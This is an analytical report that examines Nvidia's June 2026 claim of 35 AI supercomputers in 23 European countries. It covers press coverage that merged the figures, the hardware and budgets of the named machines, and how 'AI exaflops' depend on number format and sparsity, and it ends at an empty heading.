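# Nvidia's June 2026 announcement of 35 AI supercomputers in 23 European countries

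## What Nvidia announced on 22 June 2026

Nvidia is an American company and the largest maker of the chips that train and run AI models. On 22 June 2026, the first day of a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, it announced that 35 supercomputers built on its technology were in development across Europe. It also said that 800 "AI exaflops" of computing power had entered service or been announced in Europe since the previous year. Many news reports treated these two separate statements as one. Public bodies are buying most of the machines Nvidia named, and research centres will run them.

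### Chips, supercomputers and exaflops

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, which requires the same small calculation for millions of points at once. A conventional processor, or CPU, works through a few streams of varied instructions very quickly, while a GPU applies one instruction to thousands of numbers at the same time. Running neural networks, the programs behind current AI, mostly involves multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do most of the multiplications together because they do not depend on one another.

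A model learns during training, when the computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error and slightly adjusts its parameters. Inference means using the finished model to get answers. A large training run occupies many GPUs for weeks and requires them to exchange results constantly, whereas inference consists of many separate requests. Inference can also use lower-precision numbers, which is the main reason Nvidia quotes a higher speed for inference than for training on the same machine.

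A supercomputer joins thousands of processors with a network fast enough for them to work on a single problem. No fixed speed defines one, and people in the field mostly go by the TOP500, a ranking of 500 machines published every June and November. Its compilers rank machines by Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a very large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. They give the result in floating-point operations per second, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. An exaflop is 10^18 of these operations a second. If all eight billion people on earth did one calculation a second, they would need about four years to match one second of an exaflop machine's work.

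Only five machines in the world reached an exaflop on Linpack in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine, in Shenzhen, led with 2.198 exaflops, using only CPUs and drawing about 42 megawatts. JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, came fifth with 1.000 exaflops and was the only European machine of the five. The order at the top was the same in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). An "AI exaflop" counts operations on the shorter numbers that AI uses, usually as a theoretical peak, and gives far higher figures than Linpack does for the same hardware.

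Nvidia was founded in 1993 and now earns nearly all its revenue from data-centre products. Nvidia (2026) reported that these brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue for the three months to 26 July, and that total revenue was more than double the figure of a year earlier. Nvidia found its technology in 81% of the June TOP500, but only 238 of the 500 machines had its GPUs and 376 had its networking equipment, so the 81% must include many computers that do their calculating on other companies' chips. TOP500 listed three of the ten fastest machines with Nvidia technology and four with processors from Nvidia's rival AMD.

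The conference, ISC High Performance, is part scientific meeting and part trade fair. Harold (2026), in *European AI factories everywhere, still Nvidia*, calls it the main EU supercomputing event. In 2026 it ran from 22 to 26 June, with tutorials, workshops, an exhibition hall and a student team contest, and the compilers of the TOP500 presented their June list there. This makes it a natural week for manufacturers to release news. Nvidia's conference page (2026) carried eight items, including one on the 35 European machines and one on Rubin, the company's next generation of GPU.

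### The claims

Nvidia (2026) titled its press release *Europe Unveils a Record 35 New NVIDIA AI Supercomputers*. The release opens with four summary points, and some of the best-known numbers appear only in those points or only in the full text that follows.

| Subject | Nvidia's words | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | "a record 35 NVIDIA AI HPC supercomputers are in development across Europe" | Full text |
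| Countries | "across 23 countries" | Summary |
| Users | "more than 3 million researchers" | Full text; the summary has "over 3 million" |
| Nvidia's share | "over 90% of Europe's AI factory buildout" | Summary; the full text has "the majority" |
| Computing power | "800 AI exaflops deployed or announced since last year" | Both |
| Rank in history | "Europe's largest one-year expansion of supercomputers" | Full text |

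"HPC" stands for high-performance computing, an older name for supercomputing. "In development" is the loosest term in the release. It could describe a machine that is on order, half installed or only planned with funding, but at least one of the "35 new" supercomputers was already running. In a blog post about that week's rankings, Nvidia counted JUPITER among the 35. JUPITER had posted its 1.000 exaflops seven months before the announcement, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and European countries jointly buy supercomputers, lists JUPITER as operational in EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026), published the day after Nvidia's announcement.

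The number 23 comes from a summary point in the release, which lists five projects "and more" building on Nvidia infrastructure "across 23 countries". No sentence in the release links this number to the 35 machines, though most reporters took it to mean that 23 countries host them, which is the natural reading. The five projects are an upgrade to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, Blue Swan in Bavaria, IT4LIA in Italy, HammerHAI in Stuttgart and Mimer in Linköping. They are in four countries, and the summary point names no project in the other nineteen.

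Nvidia gives no source for the 3 million researchers and does not define who counts as one. It uses the word "equipping", which suggests the figure counts people with access to a machine. The legal notice at the end of the release lists the claim that Europe is building infrastructure to put AI "in the hands of millions of researchers" among the "forward-looking statements", which the company does not guarantee.

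The two versions of the market-share claim are compatible, because over 90% is a majority and the full text covers only Hopper and Blackwell, two successive generations of Nvidia GPU, while the summary refers to Nvidia infrastructure in general. But Nvidia doesn't specify what the 90% measures, which could be sites, chips, exaflops or money, or what the total is. The total depends on the meaning of "AI factory", a term the EU uses for a public supercomputing centre with AI computers and support services and Nvidia uses for any data centre built for AI.

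Nvidia gives the 800 exaflops figure in the same sentence as the market share, without making clear whether it covers Europe's whole AI factory buildout or only Nvidia's part of it. The figure includes computers "deployed or announced", and Nvidia does not say how much of the total is already running. It can hardly cover all AI computing in Europe, since Nvidia (2025) had announced more than 3,000 exaflops for just four technology companies a year earlier.

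Nvidia names no earlier year for comparison with the "largest one-year expansion". It also does not make clear whether it is counting machines or adding up their speed. A count of machines would give Mimer, with 400 GPUs, the same weight as IT4LIA, with more than 8,000.

Much of the rest of the release consists of endorsements and examples. Three directors at computing centres in Barcelona, Stuttgart and Italy praise the projects, as does Bavaria's science minister, who promises the biggest GPU cluster at any German university. The examples include work on gas turbines that burn hydrogen, where Siemens Energy has used Nvidia software to cut simulation times by up to 77%, and on linking quantum processors to supercomputers.

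### How the wording changed

Nvidia was the first to change the release's wording. On its conference page, it changed the headline from "Europe Unveils" to "NVIDIA Unveils" and described the machines as serving "sovereign AI" instead of "continental AI". The first change shifts credit from the buyers to the supplier. The second introduces the political idea of control over one's own computing, which the release touches on only in an Italian official's quotation about "technological autonomy".

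The hardware site Wccftech went much further. *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) opens with 35 "brand new supercomputers offering 800 Exaflops of compute" and describes Nvidia's technology as "being deployed". This presents machines in development as already being delivered, and attributes to the 35 machines a figure that the release gave for Europe's AI factories. The next paragraph corrects the machines' status with the phrase "deployed & announced", but the article ends by again crediting the 35 with 800 exaflops.

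Mujtaba also wrote that Nvidia and its partners had unveiled a "multi-year collaboration", but the release describes only separate projects with separate owners. He listed Rubin among the chips in the 35 machines, although the release names only Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia had published its Rubin news for the same conference, and the article blends the two announcements.

*Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (Gibson, 2026), published on the South African trade site IT-Online, reprinted most of Nvidia's text almost word for word, including "in development" in the first sentence and "deployed or announced" in the third paragraph. Only the headline described Europe as deploying the machines, so someone who saw it in search results and didn't open the article would have thought the 35 computers were arriving.

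Other reports made similar changes. Violante (2026), in *NVIDIA porta 35 supercomputer AI in Europa*, wrote that Nvidia would install 35 supercomputers with 800 exaflops, which makes the chip supplier the builder as well. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Plans Major AI Supercomputer Expansion Across Europe With 35 New Systems* says the systems "together" provide up to 800 exaflops. Neowin's *NVIDIA announces 35 new AI HPC supercomputers across Europe* (2026) says all 35 are due to open "this year", although Nvidia had given no date.

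The mistake was avoidable, although the release makes it easy by putting 35 in the headline, 23 countries in the first summary point and 800 exaflops in the second. The Quantum Insider's *Europe Expands Quantum-GPU Computing as NVIDIA Announces 35 New AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes the machines as "under development", gives the 800 exaflops in a separate sentence and attributes the "largest expansion" claim to Nvidia. Harold also keeps the numbers separate.

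The 800 exaflops are AI exaflops, a different quantity from the Linpack exaflops used in the TOP500, and the merged version can badly mislead readers who confuse the two. Spread over 35 machines, 800 exaflops would come to almost 23 each, about ten times the measured speed of LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer. Those readers would conclude that Europe was about to overtake everyone else by a wide margin. Mujtaba writes "AI Compute" in his headline but only "compute" in his opening sentence, and Violante's headline gives the 800 as plain exaflops.

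### What the release leaves out

Nvidia's announcement describes only five of the new systems in any detail and does not list the others. It gives no total price or delivery dates. It also does not state the number format used for the 800-exaflop figure, and the choice of format can double the result. Nvidia quotes separate training and inference speeds for each of the five machines, such as 82 and 164 exaflops for IT4LIA and 4 and about 7 for Mimer. The five total roughly 125 exaflops for training and 241 for inference. If all five are included in the 800, they account for about 16% or 30% of it, depending on whether Nvidia was counting training or inference exaflops.

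The release also omits the companies that assemble the computers, so it gives a lopsided picture of who does what. Public bodies such as EuroHPC, ministries and universities buy most of the named machines, and computing centres run them. Integrators such as HPE, Dell and Bull install the processors in racks and build the complete system. According to TOP500, HPE built six of the world's ten fastest machines, and Eviden, which owns the Bull line, supplied the platform for JUPITER. Nvidia supplies the chips and, increasingly, the networking and software used with them.

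Nvidia defines almost none of the terms on which the size of its announcement depends. The most basic question is what counts as one of the 35 supercomputers. Others are what an AI exaflop measures and how far along a machine must be to count as "in development". To understand what Nvidia means by "AI factory", readers need to know who owns the computers, who pays for them, who may use them and for what. They also need to compare the "record" with AI computing elsewhere in the world, and to know how much control Europe gains from "sovereign" machines whose main chips come from an American company.

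## The machines: what counts as one of the 35

Nvidia did not define "supercomputer" in its release, but the five systems it described suggest what it meant. All five use Blackwell GPUs, mostly in the same four-GPU module. They differ mainly in size, network and builder.

### How the parts fit together

Each GPU in these machines works with a Grace processor, a CPU that Nvidia designed to accompany its GPUs. The CPU runs the operating system, fetches data and assigns work, and the GPU does the multiplying. In most older servers, the GPU sits on a plug-in card and receives data through a general-purpose slot, which is slower than the GPU's own memory. Nvidia mounts Grace CPUs and Blackwell GPUs on one board and connects them directly, so a GPU can use the CPU's memory when its own is full. The "GB" in the product names stands for Grace Blackwell.

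The GB200 NVL4 is a board with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace processors. "NVL" refers to NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, and the 4 is the number of GPUs it connects. Larger machines use more boards. Mimer will have 100, and IT4LIA needs about 2,000.

The GB300 NVL72 fills a rack. It has 36 Grace processors and 72 GPUs that use a later version of Blackwell. NVLink switches let each GPU exchange data with any other in the rack at full speed. Of the five named systems, only the MareNostrum 5 upgrade includes these racks, and it combines them with NVL4 boards.

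NVLink works only within a board or rack. Beyond that, most of the machines use InfiniBand, a type of network that moves data directly from one computer's memory to another's without involving the operating system. Three of the five use Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand platform, which carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second through each port. NVLink can carry 900 gigabytes a second into a Blackwell GPU and the same amount out. A GPU with one such port can therefore exchange data with GPUs linked to it by NVLink about nine times as fast as with the rest of the machine.

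### Why the network decides how many GPUs can train one model

Thousands of GPUs can train a single model only if they keep exchanging results. In the simplest method, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works through a different batch of examples. It then computes its own list of small corrections to the parameters. The GPUs have to average these lists before they start the next batch so that their copies of the model stay identical.

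For a model with 10 billion parameters, each GPU's list of corrections takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. With the usual way of averaging, every GPU sends about twice that amount, 40 gigabytes, and receives as much. This takes 0.4 seconds through a Quantum-X800 port and 32 seconds over a 10-gigabit office network. If the calculation for one batch takes two seconds, GPUs on the office network would spend more than nine-tenths of their time waiting. Engineers can shorten the wait by sending the first corrections while the GPU is still calculating the others, but this would save at most two of the 32 seconds.

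Training is harder when a model doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU. Engineers then often split each layer across several GPUs, which have to combine their partial results at every layer, many times per batch. In practice this works well only over NVLink, so up to four GPUs can share a layer on an NVL4 board and up to 72 in an NVL72 rack. Owners of NVL4 machines can still train large models by putting successive layers on different boards, which requires less traffic between boards than splitting each layer across them, but they have less freedom in how they divide the work. The same limit applies to inference with very large models.

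The five machines are not equally well connected. Blue Swan will use Quantum-2, the previous generation of InfiniBand, with half the speed per port. Mimer will use 400-gigabit Ethernet with Nokia switches instead of InfiniBand, according to *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026) by NAISS, the Swedish national supercomputing organisation that will operate the machine. Nvidia's description mentions only its own ConnectX-8 network adapters. At Mimer's network speed, the exchange in the example above would take 0.8 seconds, which is tolerable for a machine of 400 GPUs. Because the switches come from Nokia and the storage from IBM, Nvidia's phrase "full-stack NVIDIA AI infrastructure" fits Mimer only loosely.

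### Cooling, storage and software

A Blackwell GPU turns a kilowatt or more of electricity into heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Builders pack the GPUs closely because short cables are faster and cheaper, and at that density fans can't remove the heat. IT4LIA, HammerHAI and Mimer all have liquid cooling, in which a fluid carries the heat away from the chips. Density is still rising. On the day it announced the 35 machines, Nvidia (2026) also announced that five manufacturers had designed systems for its next GPU generation, Rubin, with up to 144 GPUs in a rack.

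Storage has to supply training data fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. It also holds checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that operators save at intervals so they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. HammerHAI and IT4LIA will both use a system from VAST Data. NAISS is adding encryption key management software to Mimer because it expects users to bring sensitive data. JUPITER has 20 petabytes of flash storage. Its disks and backup are a separate purchase, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*, so the price of a supercomputer doesn't always include all its storage.

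The buyers call these systems "AI-optimised", and much of the difference from an ordinary supercomputer is in the software. Scientists traditionally submit a job to a queue and collect the results later. Companies that build AI products mostly use containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and Kubernetes, which starts containers and moves them across many computers. In its award notice for the Italian machine, *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026), EuroHPC JU asks for Kubernetes alongside the traditional queue so that private firms can move their work over more easily. Mimer's proposed software uses Kubernetes too.

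### The five named machines

EuroHPC has published the builder and budget of four of the five.

| Machine | Site | Builder | GPUs | Budget | Budget per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | Bologna | E4 and Dell | over 8,000 | €290 million | about €36,000 |
| MareNostrum 5 AI upgrade | Barcelona | Fsas Technologies and Telefónica | no figure in the release | about €129 million | – |
| HammerHAI | Stuttgart | HPE | over 850 | €55 million | about €65,000 |
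| Blue Swan | Erlangen and Garching | not named in the release | 1,000 | not given in the release | – |
| Mimer | Linköping | Bull | 400 | €29.76 million | about €74,000 |

IT4LIA is by far the largest. By Nvidia's count, it has nearly four-fifths of all the GPUs in the four systems with published figures, and twenty times as many as Mimer. The university consortium CINECA will run it at the Tecnopolo in Bologna. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), Dell will manufacture the machine and E4 Computer Engineering will integrate its servers, network, storage and software. E4, which comes from the surrounding region of Emilia-Romagna, led the joint bid with Dell, although the award notice classes it as a micro, small or medium-sized firm.

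The Barcelona Supercomputing Center already runs MareNostrum 5 and is adding a section for AI. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026) names Fsas Technologies, a subsidiary of Fujitsu, and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica as leaders of the winning consortium. The announcement describes the chips only as "next-generation GPUs". Nvidia names the model but doesn't give the number of GPUs. If each GPU trains at the speed Nvidia quotes for IT4LIA, the upgrade's 20 exaflops would take about 2,000 of them, at around €65,000 each. The real number could differ, since part of the upgrade uses the later version of the chip.

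HPE will make and install HammerHAI at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (EuroHPC JU, 2026). With four GPUs to a board, "over 850" GPUs means at least 852. Mimer's builder, the French company Bull, won the contract against four other bidders. Both machines are small by the standards of commercial AI.

Blue Swan differs from the others. It is a Bavarian project to build the state's own foundation model, a large general model that people can adapt to particular tasks, and the computers are for that project. Nvidia doesn't mention EuroHPC in its description of Blue Swan. The machines will be at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, near Munich.

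### What the price per GPU includes

Dividing IT4LIA's €290 million by its 8,000 GPUs gives €36,250 per GPU. The same calculation for HammerHAI, with 850 GPUs, gives about €64,700. Both results are upper limits because Nvidia writes "over" before each GPU count. The two systems use the same type of chips and boards, so HammerHAI in Stuttgart appears at first sight to be paying nearly twice as much per GPU as IT4LIA in Bologna.

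The budgets cover much more than GPUs, however. EuroHPC's figures include the acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of the whole system, including the network, cooling equipment and storage. HammerHAI and IT4LIA each have a separate partition for inference that uses chips from the Dutch company Axelera AI, and IT4LIA's also has European-designed CPUs. Mimer has a small CPU-only partition. EuroHPC's announcements don't break the budgets down by component, so the cost of a GPU can't be calculated from them.

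Mimer and IT4LIA make a somewhat better comparison. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026) and the IT4LIA notice both give a 72-month contract and a price without VAT. The gap in cost per GPU is even wider here. Mimer costs about €74,400 per GPU, or €1.42 per GPU-hour over every hour of the six years, against €0.69 per GPU-hour for IT4LIA. These figures exclude what the operators pay for electricity, staff and buildings.

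Size probably explains part of the gap. Every machine needs some storage, management servers, software and installation work, however few GPUs it has. If these cost the same everywhere, the two budgets would imply a fixed cost of about €16 million plus €34,000 per GPU. The same formula would put HammerHAI at €45 million, €10 million below its real budget.

The formula is less accurate for MeluXina-AI, a machine in Luxembourg that Nvidia did not name. It gives €51 million, but the budget is €80 million for 1,008 GPUs on the same NVL4 boards, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). MeluXina-AI costs about €79,400 per GPU, more than twice as much as IT4LIA, but the two have the same builders, so the choice of builder can't explain the difference. Luxembourg may need some equipment twice because it is dividing the machine between two sites, and Italy may have got a discount for a very large order, but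 EuroHPC has not published enough to test either explanation.

The way EuroHPC buys may also affect the price per GPU. In both award notices, the winning price matches the estimated value to the euro, although five companies or groups bid for each contract. This suggests that EuroHPC set the sum and the bidders competed over how much they could offer for it. The price per GPU would then depend on how each buyer weighed GPUs against storage, software and support, so a low price does not show that the buyer got a better deal.

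### When one supercomputer becomes two

The number of supercomputers depends on what counts as one machine. A buyer might count contracts, an engineer might count groups of processors that share a fast network, and the TOP500 counts systems that have run Linpack. These methods give different counts for several of the machines Nvidia mentions.

MareNostrum 5 already appears in the ranking as two machines. In June, EuroHPC JU (2026) listed its GPU partition in 16th place, with 175.3 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), and its general-purpose partition in 61st, with 40.1. Eviden supplied the technology for the GPU partition, and Lenovo for the general-purpose one, which has no GPUs. The AI upgrade adds a section from a third supplier. EuroHPC treats the three sections as one upgraded supercomputer, while Nvidia lists the upgrade under a headline about "new" supercomputers.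 Based on the hardware alone, the upgrade could reasonably count as a new machine, since it could train models without the older sections.

There is a precedent for counting an upgrade as a separate machine. CINECA, in Bologna, upgraded its supercomputer Leonardo with a system called LISA, which entered the TOP500 under its own name in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC presents JUPITER as one machine with a GPU module and a CPU module, but the fifth place in the ranking belongs to the GPU module alone.

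Blue Swan raises the opposite problem, because it is one project with computers in two towns, Erlangen and Garching, about 150 kilometres apart. A signal takes roughly three-quarters of a millisecond to travel between them through optical fibre, hundreds of times as long as between two computers in the same hall. This delay would slow GPUs that must combine their corrections after every batch, and the link between the towns would also need enormous capacity. It makes more sense to run separate jobs at each site. Nvidia does not say how the 1,000 GPUs are divided, but the Bavarian science minister has boasted of the biggest GPU cluster at a German university, which suggests that Erlangen gets a large share.

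MeluXina-AI raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is split between Bissen and Bettembourg, about 30 kilometres apart. EuroHPC bought it under one contract and one name and counts it as one supercomputer. By that standard, Blue Swan is also one. An engineer who wanted to know the largest model each could train might count each as two.

There is no clear size cutoff either. *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide* (Porter, 2025), a post on Nvidia's blog, uses "AI supercomputer" for a machine with fewer than 100 GPUs at the Tokyo University of Technology, and also covers an American system with 100,000. If Nvidia used the same standard for Europe, the 35 could include university clusters a quarter of the size of Mimer.

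### How much of the list can be reconstructed

Nvidia named five of the 35 machines in the text of its release, and the caption of the accompanying map only repeats the total. Nvidia also counted JUPITER in its blog post on the June rankings, which makes six. These six are in Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, which leaves 29 machines unidentified and 19 countries with no identified machine.

National machines must account for much of the rest. EuroHPC had bought only twelve supercomputers by its own count, and it oversees 19 AI factories. At least one of those factories, in Finland, has chosen another chip supplier for its new machine. Even if each of the other 18 had one machine on Nvidia's list, 17 of the 35 would have to come from elsewhere. This fits the release, in which Nvidia mentions national centres and academic institutions alongside AI factories.

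Several other machines are plausible members, with varying degrees of evidence.

| Machine | Country | Reason to include it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeluXina-AI | Luxembourg | Same NVL4 boards as in all five named systems | EuroHPC signed the contract a month after the announcement |
| Blue Lion | Germany | Nvidia promoted it in another release on the same day | It uses Rubin, which the release on the 35 does not mention |
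| Gefion | Denmark | On Porter's list of major European systems | Already in service |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | On Porter's list | Already in service |
| LISA | Italy | New in the TOP500 in 2026 | An upgrade to Leonardo |
| Arrhenius | Sweden | New national machine in Linköping | No public link to the 35 in its contract announcement |
| FRIDA | Slovenia | New system with Blackwell GPUs | Already started up by the time of the announcement |

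None of the doubts is decisive. Nvidia counted JUPITER although it was already running, and the MareNostrum 5 project is an upgrade. Blue Lion and Blue Swan are separate machines with different generations of GPU, but they are easy to confuse because the Leibniz centre will host Blue Lion and part of Blue Swan. Arrhenius and Mimer are also separate, although both will be in Linköping. PDC's *Contract signed for new Arrhenius national supercomputer in Sweden* (2025) names HPE as the supplier of Arrhenius, whereas Bull is building Mimer. FRIDA appears in a headline linked from ServerNews' *Европа получит 35 суперкомпьютеров на чипах NVIDIA* (2026), a Russian report on Nvidia's announcement.

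If all seven belong, the list reaches 13 machines in eight countries. Universities and ministries announce their own systems, so more candidates exist, but Nvidia did not necessarily count every machine that uses its GPUs. Without Nvidia's list or its rule for counting, nobody can confirm that the total is 35 or check whether Nvidia counted any project twice.

LUMI-AI, the new system for the Finnish AI factory, can be ruled out because it will use AMD GPUs, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC called it the sixth contract for an AI factory supercomputer. The other five, for IT4LIA, the MareNostrum 5 upgrade, HammerHAI, Mimer and MeluXina-AI, are all for machines that use Nvidia chips. But LUMI-AI has the largest budget of the six, at €387.8 million, so the Nvidia machines account for only about 60% of the money. EuroHPC didn't sign the LUMI-AI contract until the end of August. In June,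 when Nvidia put its share of the "AI factory buildout" at over 90%, every AI factory contract EuroHPC had signed was for a machine with Nvidia chips.

The number of countries is even harder to check than the number of machines, because Nvidia may have counted countries that are partners in a project as well as those that host one. Among the projects it named, the Barcelona AI factory includes Portugal, Türkiye and Romania as partners, and IT4LIA includes organisations from Austria and Slovenia. The five named projects have hosts in four countries but involve nine if partners are counted. If Nvidia counted partners, far fewer than 23 countries may host a machine.

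## What an AI exaflop measures

Nvidia gives the size of the European buildout in AI exaflops, a unit with no agreed definition. IT4LIA, the largest of the five named machines, could be rated at 41, 82 or 164 AI exaflops, depending on how many bits are in the numbers it multiplies and whether the count includes multiplications that the chips skip. Nvidia did not state either in its release, but its data sheets and the GPU counts are enough to work out most of what the figures mean.

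### Number formats

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, in which 6.02 × 10^23 stands for a 24-digit number. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent and the rest hold the leading digits. More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more digit bits allow finer steps between neighbouring numbers. Neural networks mostly multiply two such numbers and add the product to a running total, which manufacturers count as two floating-point operations.

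FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, so it stores π as 3.141592653589793. FP16 keeps three or four digits and stores π as 3.140625. The more precise of the two common versions of FP8 stores π as 3.25. FP4 can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so π becomes 3. The error can be larger for other numbers. For example, 5 becomes 4 or 6, an error of 20%.

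On its own, FP4 would turn every very small number into zero. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, avoids this by dividing numbers into blocks of 16 and storing an extra 8-bit number for each block. The chip multiplies every number in the block by this extra number, so a block of tiny numbers can use all eight of FP4's sizes. The extra number raises the average to 4.5 bits per number, which is why Nvidia puts the memory saving over FP8 at about 1.8 times rather than 2.

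Shorter numbers make a chip faster. The size of the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their number of digits, so designers can fit many multipliers for short numbers into the space of one for long numbers. The chip also has fewer bits to move, and moving numbers often takes longer than multiplying them.

Many scientific programs can't use the short formats. A climate simulation runs a very large number of time steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can build up until they spoil the answer. A neural network has far fewer steps in a row, and each step adds up thousands of products. Rounding makes some products too large and others too small, so the errors partly cancel. If they are random, the errors in 10,000 products add up to only about 100 times a typical single error. A language model then uses the results to score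 possible next words, and a small error seldom changes which word scores highest. Nvidia says that the accuracy of NVFP4 in inference is often within about 1% of that of FP8.

Training needs more precision than inference because it consists of many tiny corrections to the model's parameters. In FP8 the next number above 1 is 1.125, so if a parameter is 1 and the correction is 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1 and the correction is lost. Developers therefore keep a copy of the parameters in a longer format and use FP8 only for the large multiplications. During inference the parameters don't change, so developers can round them once, check that the model still works and leave them in FP4.

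### Structured sparsity

Nvidia also doubles most of the speeds it quotes for Blackwell by assuming structured sparsity, a method of skipping multiplications by zero. In the usual version, engineers take a model's parameters in groups of four and set the two least important in each group to zero. A group of 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The chip stores the two remaining numbers and their positions, and does two multiplications instead of four. The fixed pattern makes this fast, because the chip would have to search for the zeros if they were in random places.

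The quoted speed counts all four multiplications, although the chip does only two. Engineers use "dense" for the speed that excludes skipped multiplications. Setting half the parameters to zero usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, and developers have to train it further to recover the accuracy. Few use the method when they first train a large model, because they don't yet know which parameters they can set to zero.

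In its data sheet for Blackwell, Nvidia (2026) lists speeds with sparsity and adds in a footnote that the dense speeds are half as high. These are the peaks for one GPU on a GB200 NVL4 board:

| Format | Dense (petaflops) | With sparsity (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.04 | – |
| FP16 | 2.5 | 5 |
| FP8 | 5 | 10 |
| FP4 | 10 | 20 |

The same GPU is rated 500 times as fast at the bottom right of the table as at the top left. Some of the values are also the same, so arithmetic alone isn't enough to determine whether a figure of 10 petaflops means FP8 with sparsity or dense FP4.

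### From exaflops to GPUs

Dividing IT4LIA's 82 training exaflops and 164 inference exaflops by 8,000 GPUs gives 10.25 and 20.5 petaflops per GPU. Both results are slightly above the values in the table, but Nvidia wrote "over 8,000", and 8,200 GPUs would give exactly 10 and 20. The inference figure must be the FP4 peak with sparsity, since no other format on this GPU comes near 20 petaflops. The training figure is most likely the FP8 peak with sparsity. Dense FP4 would give the same number, but Nvidia presents FP8 as Blackwell's format for training large language models.

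The same division works for three of the other four machines.

| Machine | GPUs | Training (exaflops) | Petaflops per GPU | Inference (exaflops) | Petaflops per GPU | Inference ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | over 8,000 | 82 | 10.3 | 164 | 20.5 | 2.00 |
| MareNostrum 5 AI upgrade | – | 20 | – | 33 | – | 1.65 |
| Blue Swan | 1,000 | 11 | 11.0 | 22 | 22.0 | 2.00 |
| HammerHAI | 860 | 8 | 9.3 | 15 | 17.4 | 1.88 |
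| Mimer | 400 | 4 | 10.0 | 7 | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| Total | | 125 | | 241 | | 1.93 |

If Nvidia had used the same formats and peak speeds for every machine, the last column would be 2 throughout. Rounding explains most of the difference for HammerHAI and Mimer. The data sheet gives slightly lower speeds, 9 and 18 petaflops, for the GPUs in another Blackwell product, the HGX B200. At those speeds, Mimer's 400 GPUs would reach 3.6 and 7.2 exaflops, which round to the 4 and 7 in the release. HammerHAI's 860 would reach 7.7 and 15.5, which fit the published 8 and 15. At 20 petaflops per GPU, Mimer would have 8 inference exaflops and HammerHAI 17.

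It isn't clear why the lower speeds should apply. The count of 860 comes from *NVIDIA GB200 NVL4 by HPE (HammerHAI)*, a page about the machine by HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre. The page also lists 744 gigabytes of GPU memory per board. That is 186 gigabytes per GPU, the same as in the faster product, while the HGX B200 has 180. Power limits might explain the lower speeds, because Nvidia allows up to 1,200 watts per GPU on an NVL4 board and 1,000 in the HGX B200, and an NVL4 board with a lower limit might run more slowly. Neither HLRS nor the builder, HPE, confirms this.

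HPE specifies in a footnote to its announcement that HammerHAI's "more than 15 exaflops" of inference are "at FP4 precision". HPE doesn't mention sparsity, but the figure must include it, because the system's 860 GPUs would reach only 8.6 exaflops in dense FP4.

Blue Swan's figures, by contrast, imply 11 and 22 petaflops per GPU, each 10% above the peak in the data sheet, which no GPU of this type should exceed. Both figures would match the data sheet if the system had 1,100 GPUs, so Nvidia may have rounded the count down to 1,000. It may also have included other processors in the speed but not in the count.

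MareNostrum 5 is the hardest to explain, because rounding can't account for the gap between its FP4-to-FP8 ratio of 1.65 and a ratio of 2. The upgrade mixes NVL4 boards with GB300 racks. Nvidia rates one of these racks at 1,440 petaflops in FP4 with sparsity, 1,080 in dense FP4 and 720 in FP8, or 20, 15 and 10 petaflops per GPU. Nvidia notes that such figures include sparsity unless marked otherwise. With sparsity counted throughout, the ratio is 2 for both types of GPU, and without it the ratio is 2 for the boards and 3 for the racks.

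A mixed counting method would produce the published numbers. If Nvidia counted FP8 with sparsity throughout but used dense FP4 for the GB300 racks, the racks' ratio of FP4 to FP8 performance would be 1.5. About 1,400 GPUs in racks and 600 on boards would then give 20 exaflops for training and 33 for inference. *Adjudicada la ampliación del superordenador MareNostrum 5* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), the Spanish government's notice of the contract, says the upgrade will have one partition for training language models and another for inference. Nvidia could instead have counted only the first partition for training and only the second for inference, in which case they would need about 2,000 and 1,650 GPUs, or 3,650 together.

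The budget doesn't show which GPU count is right. With 2,000 GPUs, the cost per GPU would be close to HammerHAI's, and with 3,650 it would be about €35,000, close to IT4LIA's. If the higher count is right, the 20 and the 33 would describe different parts of the machine rather than two speeds of the whole.

The totals of 125 and 241 exaflops therefore combine figures that Nvidia seems to have calculated in slightly different ways. These differences affect the totals much less than the choice between training and inference does. IT4LIA, a single machine in Bologna, accounts for about two-thirds of either total.

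### How many chips are in 800 exaflops

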